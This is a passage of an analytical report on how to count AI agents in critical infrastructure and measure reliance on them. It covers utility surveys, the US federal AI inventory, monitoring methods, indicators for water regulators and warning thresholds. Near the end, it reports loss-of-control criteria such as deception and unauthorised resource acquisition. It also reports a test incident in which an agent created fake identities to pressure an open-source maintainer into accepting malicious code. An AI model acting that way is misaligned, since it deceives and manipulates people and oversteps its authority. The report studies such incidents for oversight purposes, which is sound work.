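Deloitte's April 2026 survey of 60 investor-owned utilities is the one survey here that reports agentic AI separately from other AI. It found that 38% were piloting or deploying agentic AI, compared with 68% for generative AI and 42% for physical AI (usually AI in machines such as robots and drones). All 60 were piloting or deploying traditional AI, T&D World reports. The categories can overlap, since an agent built on a language model could count as both generative and agentic.

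Utilities' most mature uses of AI were inspecting equipment, monitoring its condition, detecting faults early and managing outages. But these results cover all kinds of AI, and older models can do the first three jobs, so the results don't show where utilities use agents. The sample also leaves out city-owned and customer-owned utilities, many of which are small.

Much of the 38% may be pilots. National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026), which polled innovation leaders at US utilities, found that 84% of organisations need more than a year to get from pilot to full rollout, up from 66% in 2024. If agents take as long as other projects, a utility that started a pilot in the summer of 2025 would probably still have been running it when Deloitte asked. Agents for office work may be faster to roll out, because nobody has to install equipment on the network.

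The same survey found that 78% were deploying at least one AI application to manage demand for new grid connections. That figure covers all AI, not only agents. National Grid Partners is a venture capital arm that invests in AI companies.

Individual examples mostly come from offices and field work. NEETRAC (2026), a research centre for the electricity industry, listed uses such as answering questions about plant documents, raising staff productivity and inspecting equipment with drones. Baltimore Gas & Electric uses a drone system, which the slides describe as autonomous, to find cracks and decay in poles and insulators. A drone that flies a planned route while a model looks for cracks is not an AI agent, but a survey that asked about "autonomous AI" could count it.

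Conventional automation causes the same confusion. Some electricity networks can locate a fault, isolate it and restore power to the surrounding area without waiting for an operator. A survey that asked about "systems that act without approval" would count this automation, even where it contains no AI. T&D World's *75% of Utilities Face 'Higher Operational Risk'* reports that only 12% of utilities had fully deployed this self-healing technology, based on a survey of 141 North American utility and energy professionals for S&C Electric, which makes grid equipment. The US Department of Energy estimates that the technology can halve the number of customers an outage affects.

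None of these surveys measures reliance on agents. New York's order may produce better evidence. The utilities' first reports were due in mid-November 2026, but their quality depends on what the utilities can observe. An expert quoted by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. If that is right, most utilities could only estimate how many changes their agents made last month.

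### Control rooms and operational technology

Security agencies have described where AI fits into operational technology, but they haven't counted how many systems use it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published on 3 December 2025, sorts examples of AI use by the Purdue model, a standard way to divide an industrial company's computers into layers, from the sensors on a pump to the office network.

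| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Source of data for training models, mainly predictive ones |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Models that detect early signs of faults and alert operators |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
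| 4–5 | Business networks | Agents and language models that improve workflows; analysis of operational data |

Agents appear by name only in the last row of the table. The guidance describes predictive models as typical of levels 0–3 and language models as typical of levels 4–5, where they may work on data exported from the control network. This is reasonable evidence of what the agencies considered normal in late 2025, but it doesn't measure deployment, because the table combines "established and potential" applications without marking which are which.

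The guidance covers AI agents, but it advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. It also warns that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. Some retellings make the guidance sound like evidence that agents already run physical equipment. For example, *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, an opinion piece in HSToday, says the guidance pays specific attention to agents "deployed in systems that directly control physical processes".

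The guidance is more useful for designing questions about reliance. It warns that staff may lose the manual skills they would need if AI failed, and it calls for a way to return to manual control or traditional automation. It also notes that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. Operators should therefore ask suppliers where the model runs, whether the device works offline and whether the operator can switch the AI off. A regulator could collect these answers for every device to learn which functions an operator would lose by isolating its control systems.

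The available documents on electricity control rooms mostly describe AI that advises human operators. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, discusses current and potential uses of machine learning, including real-time recommendations to operators. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the US national laboratory NLR, states that grid security rules currently allow no cloud service for such tools. The laboratory's solution is a language model that runs on the operator's own premises, even on a laptop. An agent built this way would not appear in model providers' records or in scans of the internet.

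More recent evidence comes from Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, a company that sells security monitoring for operational technology. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) writes that industrial companies are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, where it can directly affect physical processes. He says only that some companies are "exploring" agents in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. He gives no numbers.

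Lee mainly argues that many operators can't see what happens inside their operational technology. Some monitor only their office systems, so after an incident they can't establish what went wrong, when or why. He reports that industrial companies with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware attacks in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Monitoring probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because companies that pay for it are likely to have better security in other ways too. Lee's company also profits if more operators buy monitoring.

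The argument still matters for anyone counting agents, whatever the right number of days. Suppose a wind farm's controller receives 500 commands a day, 20 of them from an agent (invented figures). If the farm keeps no record of who or what sent each command, its manager can't report the agent's share. When an operator without such records reports zero agents in its control systems, the answer should count as "unknown".

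Pendleton and colleagues compare the present to the 1990s, when utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet and then struggled with many cyber threats. They conclude that critical sectors increasingly rely on AI for their core operations, but they again mean AI of every kind.

### The May 2026 guidance on agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, makes the strongest official statement about deployment. Its opening sentence states that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical capabilities. It gives no figure or source for this, and CISA's (2026) similarly worded announcement of the guidance gives no figure either. "Increasingly" could describe growth from a few agents or from thousands.

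The change in wording between the two documents also does not show that agents entered control rooms in the five months from December to May. The December document lists agents under business networks and the May guidance places them in "mission-critical" work, but a mission-critical system can be an office system, and the May guidance also covers defence.

The May guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. If operators follow that advice, an agent's failure should do little damage to essential services. But some operators have gone further than the agencies recommend if agents already support mission-critical capabilities. Neither document lists agents by task, which would show whether operators are following the advice.

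In one of the guidance's fictional scenarios, reliance on an agent grows unnoticed. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems so that it can approve purchases, and checks the agent's permissions only at the start. Over time, other agents come to depend on its output and trust its actions. An attacker then takes control of the agent, and the logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted identity. An inventory would reveal the growing dependence only if it also listed, for each agent, the other agents that use its output.

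### Water

Water has the least data of any sector covered here. In their 2024 review, Crichton and colleagues found no current or near-term examples of AI in water companies' office systems or operational technology. The documents they used from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees the sector, were dated and lacked detail, so the finding is weak evidence about whether water companies use AI today.

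EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) lists the agency's own uses of AI, not those of the companies it regulates, so it can't show how many agents water companies use. The agency reported 29 uses for 2025. The inventory's definition of AI mentions an "intelligent software agent", so agents belong on the list, but the definition doesn't create a separate category for them.

There appears to be no public count of AI agents in the water sector, and no measurement of how long water companies could manage without them. Business surveys don't provide this data, because they either miss city-run water departments or don't report water separately.

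Surveying suppliers may be the cheapest way to start, because a town with 20 water staff is more likely to buy an agent than to build one. A regulator could ask the companies that sell alarm and billing software which products contain agents, which features are on by default and how many water companies have them. Those answers would show how widely agents are available. The regulator could then ask a sample of the customers whether they use the agent and who would do its work if it stopped.

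### Health

The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a good public record of the AI-enabled medical devices that companies may sell. The list is a poor measure of deployment because it doesn't show how widely each device is used. If 300 hospitals used one program that looks for strokes in brain scans and no hospitals used another (invented figures), each program would still be one entry. The list also wouldn't grow if the first program spread to another 300 hospitals.

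Most such devices do one fixed job, like the stroke programs, and so aren't agents. An agent that books appointments or handles insurance claims may not be a medical device, in which case it wouldn't appear on the list. A hospital that lost its booking agent could have to cancel a day of clinics, even though none of its approved devices had failed.

Figures for access are no better, because they don't show how many people use an agent. HSToday reports that Amazon extended its health agent to more than 200 million Prime members, who can use it to interpret test results, manage appointments and support prescriptions. The article also describes agents as embedded in patient routing and medication management, but it doesn't give the number of hospitals.

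The British official surveys leave out public health care, and OpenAI's industry ranking doesn't give a number of hospitals.

The best public count of AI uses at a hospital operator comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals and has to report its uses of AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 166 of the department's 367 reported uses supported health and medical services. The Department of Health and Human Services, which mainly funds, regulates and studies care, reported 89 such uses. Together, the two departments account for 255 of the 272 health uses in the federal inventory, so the federal total is very weak evidence about ordinary American hospitals.

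### Air traffic, rail and ports

There is little data on AI in transport, except for robotaxis, whose operators publish mileage. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an AI Analytics website that reorganises the federal government's inventory data, lists 79 transport uses of AI. The federal government runs American air traffic control, so some of these uses could be in an infrastructure operator's own systems. Others could be research, planning or the analysis of accident reports. The total doesn't distinguish between these kinds of use, or between agents and other AI.

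The transport figure may also be too low. The topics that AI Analytics lists account for 2,865 of the 3,611 uses, and some of the remaining 746, about a fifth of the total, could concern transport.

Private railways and locally run ports do not have to report to this inventory, even though they could use agents to schedule crews or book lorries into a terminal. No sector-wide count of agents in air traffic control, rail or ports appears to be public.

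Reliance in transport also needs its own measure, because a count of safety incidents would not capture lost capacity. If an air traffic system fails, controllers can protect passengers by keeping aircraft further apart, which delays flights. In an invented example, an airport handles 60 landings an hour with its scheduling agent and could handle 40 without it. The agent's failure would cut the airport's capacity by a third, even if it endangered no one.

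### Telecoms and graded autonomy

Telecoms is unusual because the industry already grades how automated its networks are. TM Forum, an association of telecoms operators and their suppliers, has a scale from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the network manages itself in all conditions. At the levels in between, software gradually takes over tasks such as detecting a problem, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it.

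The scale applies to particular jobs as well as to whole networks. Suppose an operator rates five jobs at levels 4, 4, 4, 2 and 1, where the 1 is for restoring service after a major failure. The operator could defensibly describe its network as level 3, its average, or level 4, its best grade. Neither description would show that people still do the most urgent job, so a regulator should ask for the grade of each job.

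Operators generally assess themselves using the forum's method, although the forum also offers to validate the results. Self-assessment is cheap and covers many networks, but an operator that wants to impress investors has a reason to round its grade up. Outside validation would make the grades more repeatable if assessors all judged the same evidence in the same way.

The grades don't show how many agents are deployed, because software with fixed rules can raise a network's level just as an agent can. They don't measure reliance either, because they don't show whether staff could still take over. Other sectors could copy the idea of grading each job separately, but with each grade they should also record whether an AI agent does the work and how long staff took to take over from it in the last drill.

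### The US federal inventory

Government has the most detailed public list of AI uses of any sector. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), requires civilian agencies to list each specific use of AI, including AI embedded in other software, whether it is planned, in a pilot, deployed or retired. It exempts the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most basic research.

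The 2025 count was 3,611 uses, but only 1,040 were deployed. Another 1,479 were in development or on order, 440 were pilots and 314 had been retired, according to AI Analytics. The remaining 338 had no stated stage. The total therefore overstates what agencies had in operation by a factor of up to three and a half.

The estimated growth in agencies' AI use cases from 2024 to 2025 depends on which 2024 total is used. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported a 105% increase from a 2024 base of 1,757. However, several agencies had missed the 2024 deadline, and that year's total later rose to 2,133, according to FedScoop. Growth from the updated total was 69%.

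Part of that growth came from a change in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which a NASA spokeswoman attributed to the inclusion of research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the total rose 51%, from 2,115 to 3,186. Even that could overstate real growth, since other agencies may also have reported more thoroughly.

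The number of participating agencies is also unclear. Brookings counts 41 agencies that documented uses, while Government Executive counts 56 that submitted inventories. Agencies with nothing to list individually may explain the gap. For example, the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists only office products. Compliance has also been uneven. FedScoop reports that the Small Business Administration first published its inventory in spring 2026, although it had used AI since at least 2021.

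### Whether the inventory flags agents

OMB's inventory form has a multiple-choice question on the type of AI, but the guidance doesn't list the choices. The summaries by FedScoop and AI Analytics give no figure for agents. The form has no field for how far a system acts without a person's approval, so the inventory can't be used to sort agents by autonomy level.

GAO, Congress's auditor, has already examined generative AI separately in earlier inventories. An analyst could look for agents by searching the descriptions of each system's purpose and outputs for signs such as updating records or sending messages. The search would miss agents with vague descriptions and could include software that only drafts messages for a person to send.

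It would also miss agents in the most common office jobs. Agencies may report 20 widespread uses collectively, unless a use is high-impact. These include writing code, booking travel, sorting help desk requests and managing security controls, all of which agents can do. A department whose programmers run, say, 5,000 coding agents could report them in a single line. In the trade commission's inventory, such a line gives only the use, the product's name and a range for the number of licences, such as 1–100.

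### What the inventory reveals about reliance

The question on the form that comes closest to measuring reliance is whether a system has a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. It applies only to deployed uses that the agency considers high-impact. By AI Analytics' count, agencies reported an established fail-safe for 37 of 445 high-impact uses, reported one in progress for 81, and gave no answer for 317.

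Some of the other 408 uses may have a fail-safe, because agencies didn't have to answer for uses that weren't fully deployed. But Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on reducing risk, so incomplete deployment doesn't explain all the gaps. Even complete answers wouldn't show how long a service takes to recover. A fail-safe might safely stop a faulty benefits system, for example, but still leave claimants unpaid for weeks.

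"High-impact" also means something different from "critical". Under the current rules, a use is high-impact if AI is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects. Brookings identified 32 uses that lost their earlier risk label between 2024 and 2025, more than half of them because the agency said AI wasn't the principal basis. An agent that only recommends decisions could go unlabelled for the same reason, even if tired staff approve everything it recommends. Health and Human Services has 447 uses, the most of any agency, and labelled only two as high-impact.

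The inventory could be more useful for measuring supplier concentration, because the form has a field for the supplier's name. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies described the development, but most of the 3,611 entries gave no such description. The supplier named may also be a contractor using another company's model.

### The Booz Allen survey of federal agencies

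In April 2026, the research firm Market Connections surveyed 105 federal IT and cybersecurity decision-makers online for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. ExecutiveBiz reports that 58% said their agencies had deployed or were piloting AI agents, and 28% were highly confident they could field them securely.

The 58% represents about 61 people. If the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be roughly nine points either way. Several respondents could work for the same large department, so the figure isn't the share of agencies with agents. It also combines pilots with deployment. In the federal inventory, pilots make up 30% of the AI uses that are either in a pilot or deployed. The proportion could well be higher for agents, which are newer.

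Booz Allen sells AI and cybersecurity services to the government, so it benefits if agencies see agents as widespread and hard to secure. Among respondents, 22% said their organisation had not settled who is responsible when an agent causes a security incident or a failure. This result is still useful for judging other sources, because an agency that hasn't decided who is responsible for an agent may not have decided who should enter it in the inventory either.

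### The sectors compared

| Sector | What is counted now | By whom | Are agents separate? | Is reliance measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, offices and field work | Utilities piloting or deploying AI (60 in the sample) | Deloitte | Yes: 38%, including pilots | No |
| Electricity, control rooms | Examples of uses, without totals | Security agencies, grid operators, laboratories | Named, not counted | No; the guidance describes the risks |
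| Water | The regulator's own 29 uses of AI, none at water companies | EPA | No | No |
| Health | Approved devices; AI uses at federal departments, including veterans' hospitals | Food and Drug Administration; federal departments | No | Barely: a fail-safe question for high-impact federal uses |
| Air traffic, rail and ports | 79 federal uses of AI related to transport | Federal agencies | No | Barely: the same fail-safe question, for federal uses only |
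| Telecoms | Autonomy level of network operations, from 0 to 5 | Operators, using TM Forum's method | No | No; a level doesn't show whether staff could take over |
| US federal government | 3,611 uses of AI, 1,040 of them deployed | Agencies, under OMB rules | No published total | Barely: 37 of 445 high-impact uses have an established fail-safe |
| US federal government | Staff who report agents at their agency (105 in the sample) | Booz Allen Hamilton | Yes: 58%, including pilots | No |

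## Combining the sources into one estimate

Most critical sectors have no direct count of AI agents, so anyone who needs a number has to build it from several imperfect sources. The procedure has seven steps:

1. State the question and the decision that depends on it.
2. Fix the unit, the population and the date.
3. Choose at least two sources whose errors have different causes.
4. Estimate a range.
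5. Check the sources against each other.
6. Publish the method.
7. Repeat the estimate on a fixed date.

A regulator deciding how many inspectors to hire might ask how many configured agents were in production at water companies on 1 October, so the unit to count would be a configured agent. Without a fixed unit, an estimate can combine figures that measure different things. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), an economic simulation of China and the United States, multiplies China's 230 million users of generative AI by 65%, the share of survey respondents whose organisations regularly used it, and treats the result as 149.5 million AI agents. But a user is not an agent, and a share of organisations can't be applied to individual users. The American figure of 44.5 million is based on the share of employees who have used generative AI at work, so the two countries'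 figures aren't comparable either.

Two sources with the same weakness can agree and both be wrong. A survey and a register, for example, will both miss an agent that nobody has noticed, but model providers' records may include it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses two methods to forecast the number of AI systems with traits such as agency and personality. One predicts adoption for each type of use, and the other starts from trends in the production and efficiency of AI chips. A mistake about consumer demand would affect the first estimate much more than the second.

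Comparing two lists can also show how many agents both have missed. Suppose a company's register lists 30 agents, a scan of its computers finds 20, and 12 appear in both (invented figures). The scan found 12 of the 30 registered agents, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all agents, the total is

30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50.

The two lists contain 38 different agents, so if the total is about 50, about 12 are on neither. This estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an agent more likely to be on the other. Well-known products are probably easier both to register and to detect, in which case the true total is above 50.

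*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents an open detector for unapproved agents on company machines, which could supply the second list. But there is no reliable general correction for hidden agents. The paper's evidence on trends includes analysts' forecasts and vendors' surveys, and the paper warns that the forecasts mostly concern company-approved software.

The published method should state how many answers each figure is based on. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents, but only 111 answered the question about deployment stage and only 35 answered the one about user numbers. Their finding that 25.7% of deployments had between tens of thousands and over a million daily users therefore refers to nine systems.

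### When to use each monitoring method

Stein compares four ways for governments to monitor agents. One is web scraping, which means automatically collecting information from company websites, news and job advertisements.

| Criterion | Public agent tools | Web scraping | Interviews and surveys | Providers' usage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives early signs | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Covers many uses | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
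| Identifies specific groups of users | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Separates regions | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Covers high-stakes uses | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Cheap and available | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Best use | Early scanning | Early scanning | In-depth analysis | Both |

Tool counts are most useful early, when officials don't yet know which uses matter. The first public tool appeared months before Coinbase's wallet for agents was announced online in mid-2025, and such wallets still hadn't shown up in surveys when Stein wrote.

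The ratings are Stein's judgements, and some depend on a regulator's powers. Surveys rate well on high-stakes uses on the assumption that the regulator can make firms disclose private information. Usage data cover many uses only if providers agree to share the data. A water regulator that has a list of companies and the power to question them could reasonably start with a survey, then use tool counts to decide what to add to the next survey. None of the four methods shows how long a service would take to recover without its agents, so the regulator would also need to run drills.

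### A worked range

Suppose a sector has 1,000 operators, and each operator that deploys agents has between 5 and 50 of them (invented figures). For the share of operators that deploy agents, suppose an analyst borrows 21% and 80% from two British surveys of financial firms, the first of which asked about AI of any kind. The total is the number of operators × the deploying share × the agents per deploying operator:

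- Low: 1,000 × 0.21 × 5 = 1,050
- High: 1,000 × 0.80 × 50 = 40,000

The high estimate is 38 times the low one. Most of that spread comes from the number of agents per operator, which varies by a factor of 10, while the deploying share varies by a factor of 3.8. The table shows how much the range would narrow if the analyst knew either quantity exactly.

| What the analyst learns | Remaining range | High ÷ low |
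|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1,050–40,000 | 38 |
| The deploying share is 50% | 2,500–25,000 | 10 |
| Deploying operators have 15 agents on average | 3,150–12,000 | 3.8 |

The most useful extra measurement is therefore an audited count of agents at a sample of deploying operators. The analyst needs the average number of agents per operator, which a few large operators can dominate. If 20 of the 1,000 operators had 300 agents each, they would have 6,000 in total, but a random sample of 100 operators would include only about two of the 20. Counting agents at all the largest operators and sampling the rest is safer.

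A sample that includes operators without agents narrows the range for both the share of operators that have agents and the average number they have. Suppose auditors visit 200 random operators and find that 100 have agents, averaging 12 each with a standard deviation of 15. The share is then 50%, give or take 7 percentage points, and the average is 12, give or take 3. Combining the two low ends, and then the two high ends, gives a range of about 3,900 to 8,600 agents.

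Nobody measured either input for these 1,000 operators, so the original range of 1,050 to 40,000 is not a confidence interval, and the true total could be outside it. A simulation can make the estimate look more precise than it is. If the analyst assumes that equal percentage increases within each input's range are equally likely and that the two inputs are unrelated, 90% of the simulated totals fall between about 1,800 and 23,000. The range is narrower only because of those assumptions. The inputs may well be related, because a high deploying share could mean that many small operators have adopted one or two agents each.

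### Eight indicators for water companies

For finance, Stein suggests tracking agents' share of transactions, their concentration in particular markets or periods, correlations in their behaviour, and early signs of stress they cause. A water regulator could start with the eight indicators below, which cover deployment, authority to act, reliance and concentration.

| Area | Indicator | Source | Frequency | Known bias |
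|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Share of people whose water company has an agent in production | Company registers, with audits of a sample | Every six months | Too low if staff install agents without telling anyone |
| Deployment | Number of configured agents in production | Company registers, with audits of a sample | Every six months | Changes when a company splits or merges agents |
| Authority | Share of changes to doses, valves, pumps and repair orders that agents make without approval | Action logs | Monthly | Too low if staff approve changes without checking |
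| Authority | Share of agents that can change settings in operational technology | Access permissions | Every six months | Misses agents that act through another system |
| Authority | Control incidents and near misses per 100,000 agent actions that change something | Confidential reports, action logs | Quarterly | Rises when monitoring improves |
| Reliance | Person-hours without water if all agents stopped together | Drills, tank capacity | Yearly | Too low if managers choose an easy day |
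| Reliance | Share of night shifts with someone who has run the works by hand in the past 90 days | Shift records | Quarterly | Too high if staff practise only in easy conditions |
| Concentration | Share of people whose company depends on the sector's most common model for a critical function | Suppliers' declarations | Every six months | Too low if suppliers don't name their models |

Companies may already have some of this information. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes a written authorisation for each agent deployment, recording its scope, authority, controls and accountable owners. The report treats an agent and its sub-agents as one system, so the records would fit a count of configured agents. A regulator still needs logs to learn what an agent did, because the authorisation covers only what it is allowed to do.

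The incident indicator can use the definition of a control incident that three US agencies gave in October 2026. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they defined it as an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Actions that an attacker causes by feeding the agent malicious instructions don't count as uninstructed. A water regulator should still record them, in a separate category, because they can also cut off customers' supply.

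Public incident lists can't replace these reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues publicly disclosed failures, and its largest group of records comes from a single research site. It has one record per event, regardless of the number of victims, and doesn't include how many agents were running, so it can't show how often agents fail.

### Why a single score would mislead

Officials may want to combine the eight indicators into one score, which is easier to explain to a minister. For example, a regulator could score each area from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more concern, and take the average.

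| Invented company | Deployment | Authority | Reliance | Concentration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 30 |

Only Company B urgently needs a fallback, but the average doesn't show this. If the regulator gave deployment twice the weight of the other areas, Company A would rank as the greater concern.

*The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) reports its indicators of AI, robots and energy use separately because a single index could hide the differences between them. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) recommends publishing a severity-weighted rate and a count of the most severe events alongside the unweighted rate, which can likewise hide rare but severe events. For example, an agent that misfiles ten letters has the same number of errors as one that sets ten unsafe chlorine doses.

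Combining indicators can work if there are past failures to test the combination against. *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Bank for International Settlements, 2018) found that debt indicators predicted crises better when combined with property prices. Its rule issues a warning only if debt crosses one threshold and property prices have recently crossed another. A water regulator could similarly flag companies that both let AI agents change chemical doses without approval and have no tested fallback.

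### How to read a change

A total can rise because operators use more agents or because more operators report them. Suppose 100 companies report 500 agents in one year, and 150 companies report 900 the next. The total has risen by 80%. But if the original 100 companies went from 500 to 600, their use grew by only 20%, and the other 300 agents belong to companies that hadn't reported before. Some of those 300 may already have been running in the first year. The regulator should publish both the growth in the total and the growth among companies that reported in both years.

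Rewording a survey question can break a data series, so that results from before and after the change aren't comparable. The US Census Bureau's change of wording in November 2025 nearly doubled measured AI adoption, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. A statistical office can measure the effect of new wording by asking a random half of respondents the old question and the rest the new one. If the old question gives 10% and the new one gives 18%, most of the jump comes from the wording. The office should still mark the break on its charts, because the gap between the two questions may change as people use AI in new ways.

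A stable average can also hide growth among some firms. In the US Census Bureau's survey, overall AI use changed little between December 2025 and May 2026 but rose among firms with at least 20 employees. Most utilities that matter to a national regulator are at least that large.

People also change their behavior to score well on an indicator. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and ranked employees on a leaderboard by the number of tokens they used. Some employees then had agents do unnecessary tasks to raise their totals, according to The Decoder's *“Tokenmaxxing” spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Amazon had told staff that the figures would not affect performance reviews, but Fortune (2026) reported that several believed managers were watching anyway. Amazon later reportedly closed the leaderboard, according to SHRM,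 a human resources association.

Regulated companies would more often have a reason to make their numbers look low. A water company could reduce its share of unapproved changes to zero by adding an "approve" button that staff press without reading. The regulator can make this harder by also testing whether staff reject planted errors. If staff miss half of them, the company has little real oversight, even if it reports 100% approval.

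### Trigger levels

An indicator is more useful if officials decide in advance what they will do when it reaches a certain value. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposes a scale with a baseline and five warning levels. The scale covers signs that AI systems are escaping human control, such as deception or acquiring resources without permission.

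| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across deployments; two or more signs together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more signs in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
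| 5 | Control has fundamentally failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring at scale |

Verma explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* that the levels are meant to help policymakers identify when to pause and intervene. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4, systems may already be in wide use and people may have too little time to contain them. The scale also doesn't measure reliance. A water company could depend completely on a well-behaved agent while the scale stayed at Level 0.

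The scale's first use showed that two careful assessors could apply its criteria to the same incident and rate it two levels apart. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) assessed several incidents in which AI agents had acted against real systems during tests, and put them at Level 2. In one case, an agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The report identified three signs in that case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Three signs in one case is a criterion for Level 4. Level 2 is still defensible, because the scale's wording leaves unclear whether that criterion is enough on its own, and the testers found no evidence of harm.

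AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* reports that many AI safety researchers see recent incidents as alignment failures, while security practitioners mostly blame companies for neglecting basic precautions. These views could lead to different responses at the same warning level.

More fundamentally, nobody has validated these thresholds. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues developed theirs mainly through four closed-door expert discussions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that no set of thresholds for severe risks from advanced AI is universally accepted, and that many existing thresholds are only weakly linked to evidence. Stein also does not establish how concentrated agents' money transfers would have to be to make cascading failures likely.

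Validation requires a record of past failures, which banking has. BIS tested whether crises could be predicted from how far a country's credit, relative to GDP, had risen above its long-run trend, using data on 42 jurisdictions and 30 crises. Among the thresholds that caught at least two-thirds of the crises, BIS chose the one with the fewest false alarms per correct prediction. In Britain, a threshold of 9 percentage points would have flagged both the 1991 and 2007 crises, along with some false alarms, while one above 11.5 would have missed 2007. Even with 30 crises, BIS urged caution because such events are rare. No comparable record exists of essential services failing because of AI agents.

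A water regulator can avoid some of this problem by basing triggers on physical limits. If a company's tank lasts eight hours and its staff took nine to restore dosing in a drill, customers would have lost water. The regulator doesn't need a history of AI failures to see that nine hours is too long. It could set the trigger at six hours, to leave a margin, and require a new drill within a month of any breach. An extra drill causes little disruption, so the regulator can tolerate some false alarms. Shutting down an agent is more disruptive and needs stronger evidence. *Beyond Component Testing* recommends deriving thresholds from an analysis of hazards, then checking them on replayed or simulated records to see how often they block harmless actions or miss dangerous ones.

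### Publishing without giving attackers a map

A full table of these indicators would be even more useful to an attacker than a list of the models that water companies use, because it would also show which companies let agents change doses and which need 12 hours to recover without them. Removing the companies' names may not help, because outsiders can often identify a company from its region and number of customers.

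Small changes between editions can also reveal information about a single company. Suppose a regional table covers six companies in March, and two of them have no tested fallback. In September it covers seven, and three have no tested fallback. Anyone who knows which company joined can guess that it has no tested fallback.

Keeping everything secret would also prevent outside researchers from finding mistakes in the estimate, and companies from seeing whether they were unusually dependent on one supplier. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the incident reports it reviewed each gave a different level of detail, and asked what a standard disclosure form should contain. In their October guidance, the US agencies leave each organisation to decide what to make public. They ask organisations to share details of control incidents voluntarily, with government first and with the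 public "where appropriate", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the questionnaire, and national totals with their ranges, and keep company-level data with the regulator. National totals are of little use to attackers, who can already assume that many agents depend on a few leading models. Recovery times are much more sensitive because they show where an attack would do the most damage. The regulator could give each company its own results next to the sector average, and let vetted researchers check the calculations on secure computers. It could also publish how many companies failed a drill, once those companies have fixed the problem.

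## Why indicators for agents lag behind those for other technologies

A regulator that adopted the indicators for water companies would have almost no existing data on agents. Statistics on several other technologies are much better. Comparing agents with these technologies shows which obstacles to measurement are serious, because observers overcame the same obstacles for some of them.

### Five technologies with better data

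| Technology | What observers count | Why the records exist |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | Machines installed and in operation | Manufacturers sell each one and answer a yearly survey |
| Driverless cars | Miles and crashes | Cars log their own distance, and regulators require crash reports |
| AI capabilities | Tasks completed in a test | Testers can give the same tasks to each new model |
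| Software vulnerabilities | Flaws with a shared identifier | Everyone who has to fix a flaw needs a common name for it |
| Algorithmic trading | Orders marked as automated | EU law requires the mark |

The International Federation of Robotics (2026), an industry association, reported that 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025. The federation bases its definition on an international standard, under which a robot must be reprogrammable and have at least three axes of movement. Two inspectors applying that definition in the same factory could get nearly the same count.

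The federation's yearbook also defines installations and operational stock separately, and has sections on departures from the standard definition and on revisions to earlier data, as the International Federation of Robotics' *Contents WR 2025 Industrial Robots* shows. The figures are linked by a simple equation:

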